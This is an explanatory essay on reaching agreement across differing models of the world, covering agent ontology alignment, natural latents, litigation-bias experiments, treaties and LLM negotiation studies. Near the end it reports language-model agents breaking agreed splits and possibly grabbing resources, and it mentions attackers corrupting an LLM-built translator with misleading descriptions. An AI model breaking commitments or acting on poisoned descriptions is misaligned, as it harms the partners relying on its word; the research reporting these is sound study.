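More rules make learning faster because they leave fewer possible meanings at each point. The logical agent is slowest because it learns nothing from evidence that might result from a misunderstanding. It also has to consider 40,320 ways of matching eight words with eight others, and it ran out of memory with larger vocabularies. An agent can learn even if its partner interprets every word at random. Starting with a bad dictionary can be worse than starting with a small one, because agents with many wrong translations took longer to correct them.

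Real instructions are harder to learn from, because the same sentence rarely appears twice. In *Vocabulary Alignment for Collaborative Agents*, Chocron and Pareti had agents learn the meanings of single words from 327 pairs of English and Spanish recipes on the website wikiHow. After about 100 recipes, the agents were doing better than agents that used an Oxford dictionary, and they eventually completed nearly 80 per cent of the recipes correctly.

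Only about 64 per cent of the word pairs the agents had learned were correct translations. Some errors were harmless. An agent that swaps the two words, matching "xanthan" with *goma* and "gum" with *xantana*, still understands "xanthan gum". Other errors can ruin the result without breaking a rule. Two agents making tea may each fetch a tea bag, believing that the other has fetched the hot water. The order of the steps is correct in both recipes, but there is no water. Agents learn to avoid such mistakes because a wrong translation that fits one recipe usually fails in others.

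Bargainers would find this method hard to use. Chocron and Pareti kept only pairs of recipes whose steps had the same structure, and their agents shared the goal of making the dish well. Parties to a single contract can't practise a hundred times first, and one may gain if the other misreads it.

### Agreeing on a definition without sharing a view

Sometimes agents understand each other's words but would define a term differently. Agents that must adopt one set of categories, like those who bargained over a line between sound and spoiled fruit, have to give up some of their own. *Meaning Negotiation as Inference* (Burato, Cristani and Viganò, 2011) describes a less demanding process, in which each agent has its own definition of a term and a range of definitions it could accept, and they look for one that both could accept.

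Each agent has some *stubborn* requirements, which set the broadest definition it will accept, and some *flexible* ones, which it can drop. For instance, an agent defining "pen" may drop the requirement that the ink is red, but not the requirement that a pen has ink. Each agent starts with a narrow definition, then broadens it or tries a different one until the other agent accepts or neither has any definitions left to offer.

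Suppose Alice's broadest definition of "vehicle" includes things with two, three, four or six wheels that have a motor, pedals or a tow bar. Bob's broadest definition leaves out six wheels and tow bars. Alice would also accept a narrow definition that includes only cars. If Bob proposes his broadest definition, Alice can accept it, because it falls between her narrow and broadest definitions. She can still think a trailer is a vehicle. But if she proposes her broadest definition, Bob will end the talks, because it is broader than anything he could accept.

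This applies the separate-model route to words. The agreed definition works for a contract about cars, but the parties still disagree about trailers. Burato and colleagues offer logical rules but no experiment, and they don't explain how an agent should choose its next proposal. They also assume that each agent can already translate the other's symbols into its own. Their method could therefore help the grower and shipper decide how much bruising "sound" fruit can have, but only once the shipper has some concept of bruising.

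### A translator that the agents write themselves

Language models can discuss meanings far more freely than the programs of 2002 could, and Janz and colleagues propose using these models to write translation software. Their July 2026 proposal is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. The draft has no official standing and expires in January 2027. It describes three possible uses in network management but doesn't test any of them.

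The draft distinguishes three kinds of difference between two systems. In a lexical difference, the systems use different names for the same things. In a grammatical difference, they arrange the same information differently. For example, one standard for optical networks describes all the layers of a network in a single map, while another uses a separate map for each layer. In a difference in content, one system makes finer distinctions than the other or has concepts the other lacks.

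When an agent meets an unfamiliar term, it first has to find out whether it lacks the concept or only the word. If it lacks the concept, it can respond in four ways.

- It can refuse the concept, which may cost the other side information it needs.
- It can apply a fixed policy, such as always following a particular source.
- It can ask a person, though doing this every time would defeat the purpose of automation.
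- It can add the concept to its own ontology and keep a record of the change.

Janz and colleagues prefer the last response when the available descriptions are good enough. If nothing works, the agents must report the gap rather than invent a match.

To build the translator, each agent first writes out the ontology implicit in its data. The two agents then discuss their differences, using descriptions, examples and reference vocabularies, and agree on which items correspond. From this they generate ordinary software that converts messages from one format to the other. The language models are involved only in building the translator, so running it takes little compute and it always treats the same message the same way. If the translator can't handle a message, the agents can talk again and revise it.

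Before using the translator, the agents test it by translating a message into the other format and back, then checking that the result matches the original. This round-trip test catches lost information, but it can't show that the meaning survived. Suppose the grower's system records a maximum temperature of 40 in Fahrenheit, which is about 4 degrees Celsius. A faulty translator copies the number into the shipper's system, which uses Celsius. Translating back gives 40 again, so the translator passes, and the shipper lets the fruit reach 40 degrees Celsius.

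Any translator that pairs items one to one can pass this test, however badly it pairs them, because translating back undoes the error. With eight terms on each side, all 40,319 wrong pairings would pass. Checking how concepts relate to each other may not help either. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of "even" and "odd". A program may contain the rule that no number is both, but the rule still holds if the program swaps the two words. To find the mistake, the agents need to compare the words with something they can both observe, such as the number 2 or the thermometer in the truck.

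Round-trip tests can also reject a translation that is good enough. If the shipper has three grades of bruising and the grower has only one, a message about the lightest grade can't return unchanged. But if compensation under the contract is the same for all three grades, the lost detail doesn't matter.

The draft recognises that agreeing on what a term means doesn't settle how a system will use it, but its main remedy is still the round trip. It also warns that an attacker could corrupt the translator by giving it misleading descriptions. The other party in a negotiation may have a reason to do the same. For example, a shipper who helps to define "bruised" would want the word to cover as little as possible.

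### When a concept is sure to carry over

None of these systems can determine in advance whether a concept will have a counterpart in the other agent's model. Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents that predict the same observations but may explain them with different hidden variables, or *latents*, and prove when a concept in one agent's model must have a counterpart in the other's.

Suppose the grower and the shipper will each inspect one of two crates from opposite ends of a truck. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the states of the crates. The grower thinks the crates tend to spoil together because the truck's cooling sometimes fails. The grower's latent, $\Lambda$, is whether the cooling failed. It is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions.

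The first is *mediation*, which means that the latent explains the whole connection between the observations. Once the grower knows whether the cooling failed, one crate provides no further information about the other:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

The second is *redundancy*, which means that either observation is enough to determine the latent. There are functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ such that

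$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

Here, this means that anyone who inspects either crate can tell whether the cooling failed.

Now suppose the shipper's model uses a different latent that also explains the whole connection between the crates. If the grower's latent is natural, we can calculate it from the shipper's. Each crate alone reveals whether the cooling failed, so the crates have this information in common. The shipper's latent explains everything the crates have in common, so it must include this information too.

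Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents come with this guarantee. The shipper could use the condition of the first crate as its latent, because once that condition is known, the first crate can't provide any further information about the second. A latent that is sure to translate must therefore be calculable from the first crate alone. By the same argument, it must also be calculable from the second alone. These two requirements make up the redundancy condition. The ripeness of the fruit in one crate fails this condition if it can't be calculated from the other crate.

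Real concepts rarely meet the conditions perfectly, but the result still holds approximately. In one of the paper's examples, Carol has a coin and initially thinks every possible bias is equally likely. She tosses it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. The same side nearly always comes up more often in both batches. Someone who has seen only the second batch would have an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

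Suppose Bob thinks about the coin only in terms of its exact bias, which explains the whole connection between the batches. The theorem guarantees that once he knows the bias, his uncertainty about Carol's winning side is at most about 0.12 bits on average. He can therefore translate his concept into hers almost perfectly, but she can't translate hers into his, because she can't tell from "heads usually wins" whether the chance of heads is 60 or 90 per cent.

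With only two tosses, there may be no translation. If Carol still thinks every bias is equally likely, she expects the tosses to match with a probability of two thirds. Bob now has a different theory, in which the first toss is fair and the second repeats it with a probability of two thirds. They give the same probability to every result, but Bob can't work out the coin's bias from his model, because his only latent is the first toss and one toss isn't enough to determine a bias. More tosses could distinguish the theories. After two heads, Carol thinks the chance of a third is three quarters, while Bob still thinks it is two thirds if he expects each toss to repeat the one before it with the same probability.

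The theorem is a limited guide to bargaining. It covers only observations that both parties predict in the same way, so it guarantees nothing about weather they forecast differently. It proves that a translation exists but doesn't show how to find it, and the agents still have to work out which of their words refer to the same thing. But Wentworth and Lorell point to signs that concepts often match in practice. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, and different neural networks seem to develop similar internal representations.

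Even when one party's concept has no counterpart in the other's model, the two may still be able to make a deal about its effects. If Bob's model has no concept of a biased coin, Carol can't sell him insurance against one, but she can sell him a contract that pays him if heads comes up more than 600 times in the next 1,000 tosses. Both can estimate what that contract is worth and count the heads.

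## How people reach agreement from different views of the facts

Carol and Bob can go on disagreeing about the coin, because the number of heads will determine who pays. Similarly, a judge will decide a lawsuit if the two sides can't settle. Experiments have measured how hard it is for them to settle even when both have read the same evidence.

### One file, two forecasts

In the early 1990s, George Loewenstein, Linda Babcock and colleagues built an experiment around a real accident in Texas. In the experiment, a motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000. Two students read the same 27 pages of testimony and reports, and each represented one side. A judge had read the same file and chosen an award, but the students didn't know the amount. Before negotiating, each student privately guessed the award, with a small reward for coming close, and said what settlement would be fair.

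The students then have up to six five-minute rounds. At the end of each round, each writes down a figure. If the defendant offers at least as much as the plaintiff asks, they settle at the midpoint. If not, each pays $5,000 in legal fees and they try again. After a sixth failure, the plaintiff gets the judge's award, which was $30,560.

*Crowd sourcing and data analytics* (Chao, Robertson and Yokum, 2018) reports that in the 1993 experiment, which had 160 students, plaintiffs predicted an average award of $38,953 and defendants predicted $24,426. They differed even more on what settlement would be fair, at $37,028 and $19,318. The real award was close to the midpoint of the two average predictions, about $31,700, so on average plaintiffs had predicted too much and defendants too little. The researchers call this a *self-serving bias*.

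Pairs whose predictions are further apart settle less often. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave the case to 49 pairs of business students, whose results counted towards a course grade. The plaintiff's prediction was higher than the defendant's by an average of $6,562 in the 39 pairs that settled and $41,800 in the 10 that did not.

Litigants who care only about money can settle only if the gap between their predictions is smaller than the fees they would save. Together, a pair can save $50,000 at the start but only $40,000 after one failed round. Unless their predictions change, a pair with a gap of $41,800 must therefore settle in the first round, which lasts five minutes. Ortner cites findings like these as evidence that optimism may cause delay. Yildiz's theory predicts delay under certain conditions, including a short deadline.

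But money can't fully explain whether people settle. In the 1993 experiment, changing the legal fees had no significant effect on how often pairs settled. People may refuse an amount they consider unfair even if they expect the judge to give them less. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) found that simulated strikes in a laboratory lasted longer when the two sides' ideas of fairness were more biased.

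### Learning the role late

Biased predictions might be linked to failed talks without causing them, because stubborn people might both predict extreme awards and refuse to compromise. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and two co-authors tested this by varying when students learned their roles. Some students learned their role before they opened the file. Others learned it just before they negotiated, after they had read the file, predicted the award and judged what was fair.

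Talks failed in 28 per cent of the pairs that knew their roles from the start and in 6 per cent of the pairs that learned them later. The pairs that learned later also reached agreement sooner and showed less bias, according to Landeo (2014) in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*. Autor (2006) points out in lecture notes on the experiment, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, that the timing of the roles no longer seems to matter once the analysis accounts for differences in the two sides' beliefs. This is what one would expect if knowing their role changes how people read the file.

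Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. People who knew their roles early again settled less often, because they gave more weight to the legal arguments on their own side. But the effect was much smaller than in 1995, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner call the replication a success, though a more cautious reading is that it reproduced only the direction of the original effect.

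The evidence that a role changes people's predictions is stronger. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, collected predictions from 391 students at two leading American law schools after a classroom exercise. In groups of three, one student argued for the government in an insider-trading case, one argued for the accused trader and one played a Supreme Court justice. More than half of the students who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who had argued for the trader. The share among students who had played justices fell in between.

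Most of these students had known their role for 40 minutes or less. They had no client and no money at stake, and they made their predictions after the argument had ended. Nobody knows how the Supreme Court would have ruled, but the roles were assigned at random, so a systematic difference between the two groups means at least one was biased.

### Listing the weaknesses in one's own case

Before negotiations began in the 1997 experiment, the researchers also told 23 of the 49 pairs that people in disputes often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and asked each student in those pairs to list some in theirs.

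| | No list | Listed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average gap between predictions | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Despite the paper's title, the students who made lists settled while still disagreeing about what the judge would do. The published standard errors imply that the gaps between the two sides' forecasts varied more from pair to pair than they did without the lists, with a standard deviation of about $29,000 instead of $20,000. But the lists removed a bias that had blocked deals. The defendant now expected the larger award about as often as the plaintiff did, and a defendant who expects to pay more than the plaintiff expects to receive is easy to settle with. Pairs with larger gaps also didn't take longer to settle.

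Warnings don't work nearly as well. Earlier research by Babcock and colleagues found that telling people about the bias changed neither their predictions nor how often they settled. The participants expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves. Spamann reminded half the students in two of the classes that they had been advocates and should now answer as neutral observers, but the reminder had no detectable effect.

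The evidence that the lists work comes from only 23 pairs, and the instructions may have hinted at what the experimenters hoped to see. *Can you trust your lawyer's call?* (Jeklic, 2023) reports more modest results from 166 people playing legal advisers. Claimants' advisers expected awards 69 per cent higher than defendants' advisers did. Jeklic tried warning them, asking them to consider the other side's perspective, and having them make a second estimate on the assumption that their first was wrong. These measures reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Still, a mediator can easily ask for a list of weaknesses, and each party can write one in private without giving up its own view of the case.

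### Lawyers, teachers and courts

Professionals also seem prone to overoptimism. In *Forming beliefs about adjudicated outcomes* (1995), the only people who were too optimistic were those assigned roles that matched their long experience. Chao and colleagues describe a survey of 481 American litigators, each of whom named a minimum goal for a current case. The median lawyer put the chance of reaching it at 70 per cent, but only 56 per cent of the lawyers reached theirs. Surveys like this are harder to interpret than experiments, because lawyers partly choose which side to work for.

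*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a study of pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Both sides argued from what "comparable" districts paid, but each side chose districts that favoured its own position. Strikes were more common where the two lists were further apart. The parties agreed about the salary figures but disagreed about which ones were relevant. Autor notes that the negotiators may have answered the study's survey strategically, and that something else may have caused the strikes.

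A neutral forecast can help by moving people a small step towards a common model. In Mexico's largest labour court, Sadka, Seira and Woodruff (2018), in *Information and Bargaining through Agents*, gave the parties in real cases a personalised prediction of the outcome. This doubled the settlement rate, but only when the worker was there to receive it. Telling the worker's lawyer wasn't enough, which suggests that an agent may not pass on, or act on, information its principal would want.

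Chao and colleagues would produce such forecasts by showing a short version of the trial to hundreds of online mock jurors. If 40.5 per cent of them found the defendant liable, and those jurors set damages at $1.42 million on average, the case would be worth about $575,000. The three authors are principals in a firm that evaluates cases this way, and they concede that researchers still need to test how closely mock jurors match real ones.

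Courts can also reduce the harm from biased forecasts by changing what happens if talks fail. Suppose a son contests a will that leaves $100,000 to a carer, and going to court would cost each of them $15,000. The son is sure the judge will find his case 60 per cent convincing, and the carer is sure it will be 40 per cent. If the judge can divide the money in proportion, the son expects to gain $45,000 after costs and the carer expects to lose $55,000, so any payment to the son between those amounts suits both. If the judge has to give everything to the side with the stronger case, each expects to win it all. The son then wants at least $85,000 and the carer will pay at most $15,000, so they can't settle.

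Andreoni and Madoff (2007), in *The Role of Judicial Discretion in Dispute Settlement*, tested these two rules in a laboratory. People were about equally overconfident under both, but significantly more talks failed when the winner took everything. This may help explain why 40 per cent of disputed wills in one American county went to trial, compared with fewer than 8 per cent of other civil cases, although disputes over wills also tend to be more emotional.

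Experiments can isolate a cause because the researchers decide who gets which role and when. But the disputes they study are small and usually concern a single sum of money, and both sides accept that a judge will make the final decision. Most of the evidence on larger disputes without such a judge comes from case studies.

### A treaty that leaves the owner undecided

By the 1950s, seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims but reserved the right to make their own. Britain asked the International Court of Justice to settle the overlapping claims in 1955, but Argentina and Chile would not accept the court's jurisdiction.

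The seven claimants and five other countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. Under Article IV, a country that signs does not give up its claim or its grounds for making one, and signing does not affect whether it recognises other countries' claims. Nothing done while the treaty is in force can support or weaken a claim, and no country may make a new claim or enlarge an existing one.

The clause about what countries do matters most in practice. In international law, a state can strengthen its claim to territory by acting as the owner, and weaken it by letting a rival do so unopposed. Any weather station could therefore be used to support a claim, and states had reason to protest every visit by foreign scientists to territory they claimed. Article IV removed those consequences. It also protected each party's disagreement point, since a country that later left the treaty would have the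 same legal claim as in 1959, whatever it believed that claim to be worth.

The other articles of the Antarctic Treaty set rules that don't depend on who owns the land. They forbid military manoeuvres and nuclear explosions, and let the parties inspect one another's stations. Australian and Russian officials disagree about whether a Russian station in the Australian sector stands on Australian soil or on land that belongs to nobody, but both can check whether it contains weapons. In 1991 the parties also agreed to ban mining, without deciding who owned the minerals.

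The Antarctic Treaty has lasted for more than sixty years without settling who owns the territory, so an agreement of this kind can work. But Antarctica has no permanent population and is expensive to exploit, which made ownership easier to leave open than in most territorial disputes.

### Specimens, forms and maps

Groups can also cooperate through objects that each group understands differently. The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer described this in a 1989 study of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, covering the years 1907 to 1939. Annie Alexander, the museum's patron, wanted to preserve a record of California's vanishing wildlife. Joseph Grinnell, its director, wanted evidence of how changing environments drive evolution. The trappers who supplied many of the animals wanted to be paid.

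Star and Griesemer use the term *boundary object* for something that each group can adapt to its own purposes but that all of them recognise as the same thing. Trappers saw a dead animal as something to sell, while Grinnell saw it as a piece of data that was nearly useless without a record of where and when the trapper had caught it. Grinnell gave the trappers instructions for preserving the animal and a standard form for recording the details, so he didn't need to teach them his theory.

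Amateur collectors used maps of California that showed trails and campsites, while the biologists' maps divided the state into ecological zones. Both sets of maps had the same outline of California, so the biologists could place a collector's find in one of their zones.

A sealed temperature logger could do this for the grower, who would read it as a guide to ripeness, and the shipper, who would read it as proof of having followed the contract. But someone has to design the shared object, and the design can favour one side. Grinnell's form recorded what he needed, and the trappers did the extra work. The study describes how cooperation worked at one successful museum, so it doesn't show how often such arrangements fail.

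### Rights without an agreed reason

While the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, adopted in 1948, was being drafted, UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, asked philosophers and public figures from different traditions what human rights were based on. Jacques Maritain, a French Catholic philosopher who took part, recounted that when someone expressed surprise that people with fiercely opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights, they answered that they agreed on the rights as long as nobody asked them why.

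Historians doubt that the UNESCO survey had much influence on the final text, but the drafters faced the same problem. Charles Malik of Lebanon drew on Christian philosophy, and Peng Chun Chang of China drew on Confucian thought. A draft of the first article described people as endowed "by nature" with reason and conscience. Brazil wanted to add that people were made in the image of God. Chang objected that many people did not share that belief. The delegates left out the reference to God and deleted "by nature", so the final article includes no claim about where reason and conscience come from.

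Forty-eight countries voted for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, none voted against it and eight abstained. Agreement became harder when governments tried to turn the Declaration into binding law. That took until 1966 and required two treaties, one on civil and political rights and one on economic, social and cultural rights. The United States has ratified only the first, and China only the second. The Declaration's list of rights was easy to accept partly because it did not commit anyone to a particular way of enforcing them.

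### Agreeing on the case instead of the theory

In 1995 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave a general account of such bargains, which he called *incompletely theorized agreements*. People may agree on a general principle, such as free speech, but disagree about what it requires. Constitutions and declarations of rights often rest on this kind of agreement. People may also agree on a particular decision without agreeing on the principle behind it. Sunstein thinks judges should usually aim to agree on particular decisions and give only modest reasons for them.

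One of Sunstein's examples is a law that protects an endangered species. One person may believe that people have duties to other species, another may worry about the ecosystem, and a third may hope that the species will yield a medicine. Each needs only one sufficient reason to support the law, and the others don't have to accept that reason. If research later rules out the medicine, the third person may stop supporting the law, but the other two still have their reasons.

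The losing side also loses less when a decision is narrow. People who lose a case about one species haven't been told that their deepest beliefs are wrong, as they would be if they lost a debate about humanity's place in nature. Sunstein adds that people who avoid the larger debate can show one another respect and leave room for their views to change.

Such an agreement may not extend to new cases. Suppose a beetle has no medical use and its ecosystem would survive without it. The person who believes in duties to other species would still protect it, but the other two would have no reason to. Critics such as the philosopher Ronald Dworkin therefore argue that judges need some theory to decide which cases are alike. Sunstein accepts that people sometimes have to turn to deeper theory, but he does not accept that they should start with it.

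### When vague words postpone the quarrel

An agreement may also last only because its wording is vague enough for each side to believe it has won. After the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 242. It called for Israel's armed forces to withdraw from "territories occupied in the recent conflict", and for every state in the area to be able to live within secure and recognised boundaries.

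The English text of UN Security Council Resolution 242, adopted in 1967, calls for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict", without "all" or "the" before "territories". Israel has read this as allowing it to keep some of the land. Arab governments have read it as requiring a full withdrawal. They cite the preamble, which rejects the acquisition of territory by war, and the French text, in which *des territoires* can mean "the territories". British and American diplomats later said they left out "the" on purpose. The two readings are still in dispute nearly sixty years later.

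Defenders of the resolution reply that a precise text would not have passed, and that the vague one gave later negotiators a starting point. Egypt and Israel both invoked it in their 1979 peace treaty, under which Israel withdrew from all of Sinai. The treaty was an achievement, but the two countries reached it by negotiating an exact border and a timetable. The resolution has not led to an agreed border in the West Bank.

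Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty also postpones a dispute, but it states clearly which question is still open and stops the parties from improving their positions while they wait. Resolution 242 left the parties to argue about whether they had already settled the question, and it had no clause to stop later events from changing what each side could hope for. Parties who want to leave a dispute unresolved would do better to say so openly and to state exactly what each must do in the meantime.

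### Treating disagreement as permanent

Joel Leibo and co-authors, most of them at Google DeepMind, applied similar ideas to AI in 2025. They argue that much AI safety work relies on an "axiom of rational convergence", the assumption that rational agents with enough time and information would end up with the same beliefs and values. They build their own theory on the assumption that disagreements will last, but they don't claim to refute the axiom. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry.

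On this view, societies hold together through conventions and institutions such as traffic laws, courts and habits of compromise. These can work even for people who dislike them. Someone may obey a ruling because they accept the court's authority, fear the penalty or benefit from the system as a whole. Leibo and co-authors conclude that AI systems should learn the norms of each setting they work in, instead of following a single set of human values. For example, blunt advice may seem honest in one culture and insulting in another.

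Some readers objected that few AI safety researchers hold the view being criticized. Many of them already think that rational agents can have any values. *Coherent extrapolated volition*, a proposal to have AI do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, is meant to act only where people's values agree. Leibo and co-authors answered that someone has to work out where values agree, and will do so from inside a particular culture. People from another culture may see the result as values imposed on them.

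Another reader objected that some practices are atrocities, and that nobody should compromise with a community that considers them essential. Under the theory, particular political systems can still condemn extreme acts such as war crimes, but as a rule they defend for practical reasons, not as a universal truth. This is unlikely to satisfy someone who thinks such acts are wrong everywhere.

A third critic expected AI systems to become far more capable than people within a few years, and thought that a theory about behaving appropriately missed the main danger. Leibo and co-authors had predicted that people and AI would go on sharing institutions descended from today's, but conceded that this forecast doesn't follow from their theory. The objection is serious because a party that no longer needs the others has less reason to keep an agreement with them. The Antarctic Treaty, for example,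 suited its members partly because none of them could easily have taken the continent alone.

Leibo and co-authors also largely reject the distinction between fact and opinion, though they accept that better information can resolve some disagreements. Their approach suits the question of who owns Antarctica, which no measurement can answer, but is less suited to the motorcycle case. The judge in that case had already chosen an award of $30,560, so a plaintiff who predicted $38,953 was wrong.

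## Experiments with language-model agents that hold different information

The students who read the file on the motorcycle accident all saw the same evidence, but each also brought other beliefs to it. With language models, researchers can control much more of what each negotiator knows. They can give one agent all the facts about a problem to check that it can find the best deal, then divide the same facts between two agents and measure how much worse their deal is.

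Two language-model agents may have different information, run on models from different companies, or use different concepts. Nearly all experiments so far have varied the information or the model.

### Ten units of stone

The most detailed experiment is by Yao, Zou and Hawkins of Stanford University, in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*. Two agents share a stock of resources, such as 10 units of wood, 10 of stone and 6 of gold. Each has three private projects that turn resources into points, and a budget it can spend on at most two kinds of resource. Unspent money is worth nothing. Each agent can send the other up to five messages, and then they submit their purchases separately. If they ask for more of any resource than there is, both get zero for that round. A game has four rounds.

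The researchers measured conflict by dividing the highest total the agents could reach together by the sum of what each could get if it had the whole stock to itself. They used ratios of 0.5, 0.8 and about 1, at which both agents could have everything they wanted.

In one scenario with strong conflict, the first agent's best project uses 3 stone and earns 9 points. The second agent's best project also earns 9 points, but uses 3 stone and 1 wood. The agents can earn at most 29 points together in a round. To do so, one agent takes 9 stone and runs its project three times for 27 points, while the other earns only 2 points from gold. If they split the stone evenly, the first agent gets 9 points and the second gets 13, for a total of 22. If they instead alternated who took the 9 stone, each would average 14.5 points a round, which is more than either gets from the even split.

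Yao, Zou and Hawkins tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash in all six possible pairings, over 720 games. They used only scenarios that every model could solve alone on the first attempt when it had all the information, so the pairs' failures don't come from an inability to do the arithmetic. The failures may not all come from misunderstanding either, because each agent's instructions were to maximise its own points. An agent that doesn't expect to get its turn later has a good reason to refuse to settle for 2 points.

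### What talking adds

The researchers also ran a smaller set of games without messages, in which each model played only with a copy of itself. When the agents' goals conflicted most, the silent pairs earned 18.0 per cent of the best possible total, and pairs that could talk earned 63.2 per cent. Talking helped even when the agents' goals were fully compatible, raising the figure from 56.8 to 87.2 per cent. Such a game may have several good plans, and the agents have to choose the same one.

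The table gives the results with messages under the strongest conflict.

| Pair | Share of best total | Rounds with too much demand | Rounds that reached the best total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two GPT-5 mini | 68.2% | 22.7% | 38.4% |
| Two Sonnet 4.5 | 63.7% | 30.0% | 27.5% |
| Two Qwen 3.5 Flash | 56.8% | 38.8% | 32.5% |
| Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini | 79.8% | 10.6% | 34.4% |
| GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash | 74.0% | 16.9% | 31.9% |
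| Qwen 3.5 Flash and Sonnet 4.5 | 63.8% | 29.4% | 21.9% |

Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini did better together than either did with a copy of itself. They did well because they seldom asked for more than was available. They didn't find the best plan especially often, as the last column shows.

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) suggests why. It finds that two copies of a model do well in games where both have to make the same choice but badly in games where they have to make different choices, because agents that reason identically cannot break the tie. Two copies of Sonnet may both go for the stone. This would also explain why the advantage of mixed pairs shrinks when there is less conflict. Under moderate conflict, GPT-5 mini earned 85.6 per cent with a copy of itself and 77.4 per cent with the weaker Qwen.

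### Two projects with one name

The researchers used the names project_a, project_b and project_c for every agent's projects, although the contents differed between agents. In the first round of one game, an agent said, "According to my game rules, project_c requires stone×2". The other replied, "My project_c needs gold×5, not stone."

Both agents were right about their own project, and both had been told in their instructions that the other party had its own projects with different requirements. But each treated its own list as the only one, and they never agreed on what was feasible.

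The researchers had another language model read all the games and label what went wrong. It found incompatible assumptions of this kind in 21 per cent of all rounds and 39 per cent of the rounds with too much demand. These figures are rough, because the labels for incompatible assumptions scored 0.53 for agreement with human judgements, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

In conversation, speakers would normally catch such a mistake by asking, confirming and correcting until they understood each other well enough for their current purpose. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan called this *grounding* in 1991. In the stone game, grounding takes at least three messages. One agent describes its projects, the other proposes a plan that suits both, and the first confirms that the plan works.

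Grounding requires much less than a common model. The two agents could have kept everything they believed about their own projects if they had noticed that "project_c" referred to two different things. In another game, an agent corrected its partner's mistake about what one of its projects needed. The partner accepted the revised plan immediately, and they reached the best total.

### Forgotten promises and plans that stick

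Yao, Zou and Hawkins identify four reasons why pairs fell short, including a lack of shared history. In half the games, they erased one agent's memory of earlier rounds. In those games, GPT-5 mini reached the best total 6.3 percentage points less often, and Qwen 7.7 points less often. Sonnet did slightly better without the history, perhaps because it usually kept talking until it ran out of messages.

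Remembering earlier rounds can also hurt results, because agents tend to stick to a plan that works but could be better, which the researchers call anchoring. In games where the projects stayed the same, they counted 339 rounds in which a pair stayed within the supply but missed the best total. The agents repeated their purchases in 29 per cent of these cases. The share was 41 per cent when both agents remembered the earlier rounds and 16 per cent when one did not.

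In about one round in eight, agents also split a resource evenly without checking whether that made sense, and nearly half of those rounds missed the best total. Agents hardly ever took turns getting the higher score. They alternated every round in only 2.2 per cent of games with fixed projects.

Finally, agents lost track of their own promises. In one game, an agent proposed to take 2 stone and 8 wood and leave 8 stone and 2 wood for the other. The other agent accepted and asked for its share. The first agent then worked out its purchase again from scratch, found that 10 wood would let it run its project twice, and asked for 10. Their requests totalled 12 wood when only 10 was available, so neither got anything. Of the rounds in which agents asked for more than was available, 42 per cent were labelled as having a broken commitment.

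The researchers interpret this as a failure to connect an earlier statement with a later action. That explanation fits this game because the agent's private reasoning never mentioned the agreed split. Other agents may have been taking whatever they could, and Yao, Zou and Hawkins leave distinguishing the two explanations to future work. Software that blocked any purchase outside the agreed plan would help in either case.

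### Telling the agents everything

If missing information caused most of the losses, agents that know each other's projects from the start should do nearly as well as one agent that sees everything. The researchers tested this in 120 games between GPT-5 mini and Qwen. They chose this pair because they considered it the weakest mixed pair under strong conflict, although in their own results the pair of Qwen and Sonnet did worse.

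| | Private projects | Projects visible to both |
|---|---|---|
| Share of best total | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Rounds with too much demand | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Rounds that reached the best total | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| Rounds with incompatible assumptions | 37.5% | 1.0% |
| Rounds with a broken commitment | 14.8% | 13.8% |
| Poor plans repeated unchanged | 23.1% | 46.7% |

The shared description almost eliminated arguments like the one about project_c, but it recovered only about 28 per cent of the missing points. Agents broke their promises as often as before and stuck to poor plans twice as often. This is a fairly direct test of how much a common model helps, since the agents were given an accurate one. It helped this pair somewhat but didn't solve the main problem.

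In a smaller test with Qwen and Sonnet, the researchers told the agents to begin by describing their projects. The share of rounds that reached the best total rose from 20.7 to 28.8 per cent. When the researchers instead told the agents to think about the other side's goals, the share fell to 16.3 per cent. Each version had only 20 games, so the drop may be due to chance.

Much newer models can do worse when they know more. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. In one task, two agents swap goods that they value differently. Each agent knows its own valuations, and the researchers vary what it knows about the other's.

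In one example with two copies of Claude Sonnet 5, agents that knew only their own values swapped one unit for one and got half the possible gain. When each also knew which good the other preferred, they swapped two for two and got all of it. When they knew each other's exact values, one agent gave a single unit for two and gained more, but the total gain fell to three quarters of the maximum.

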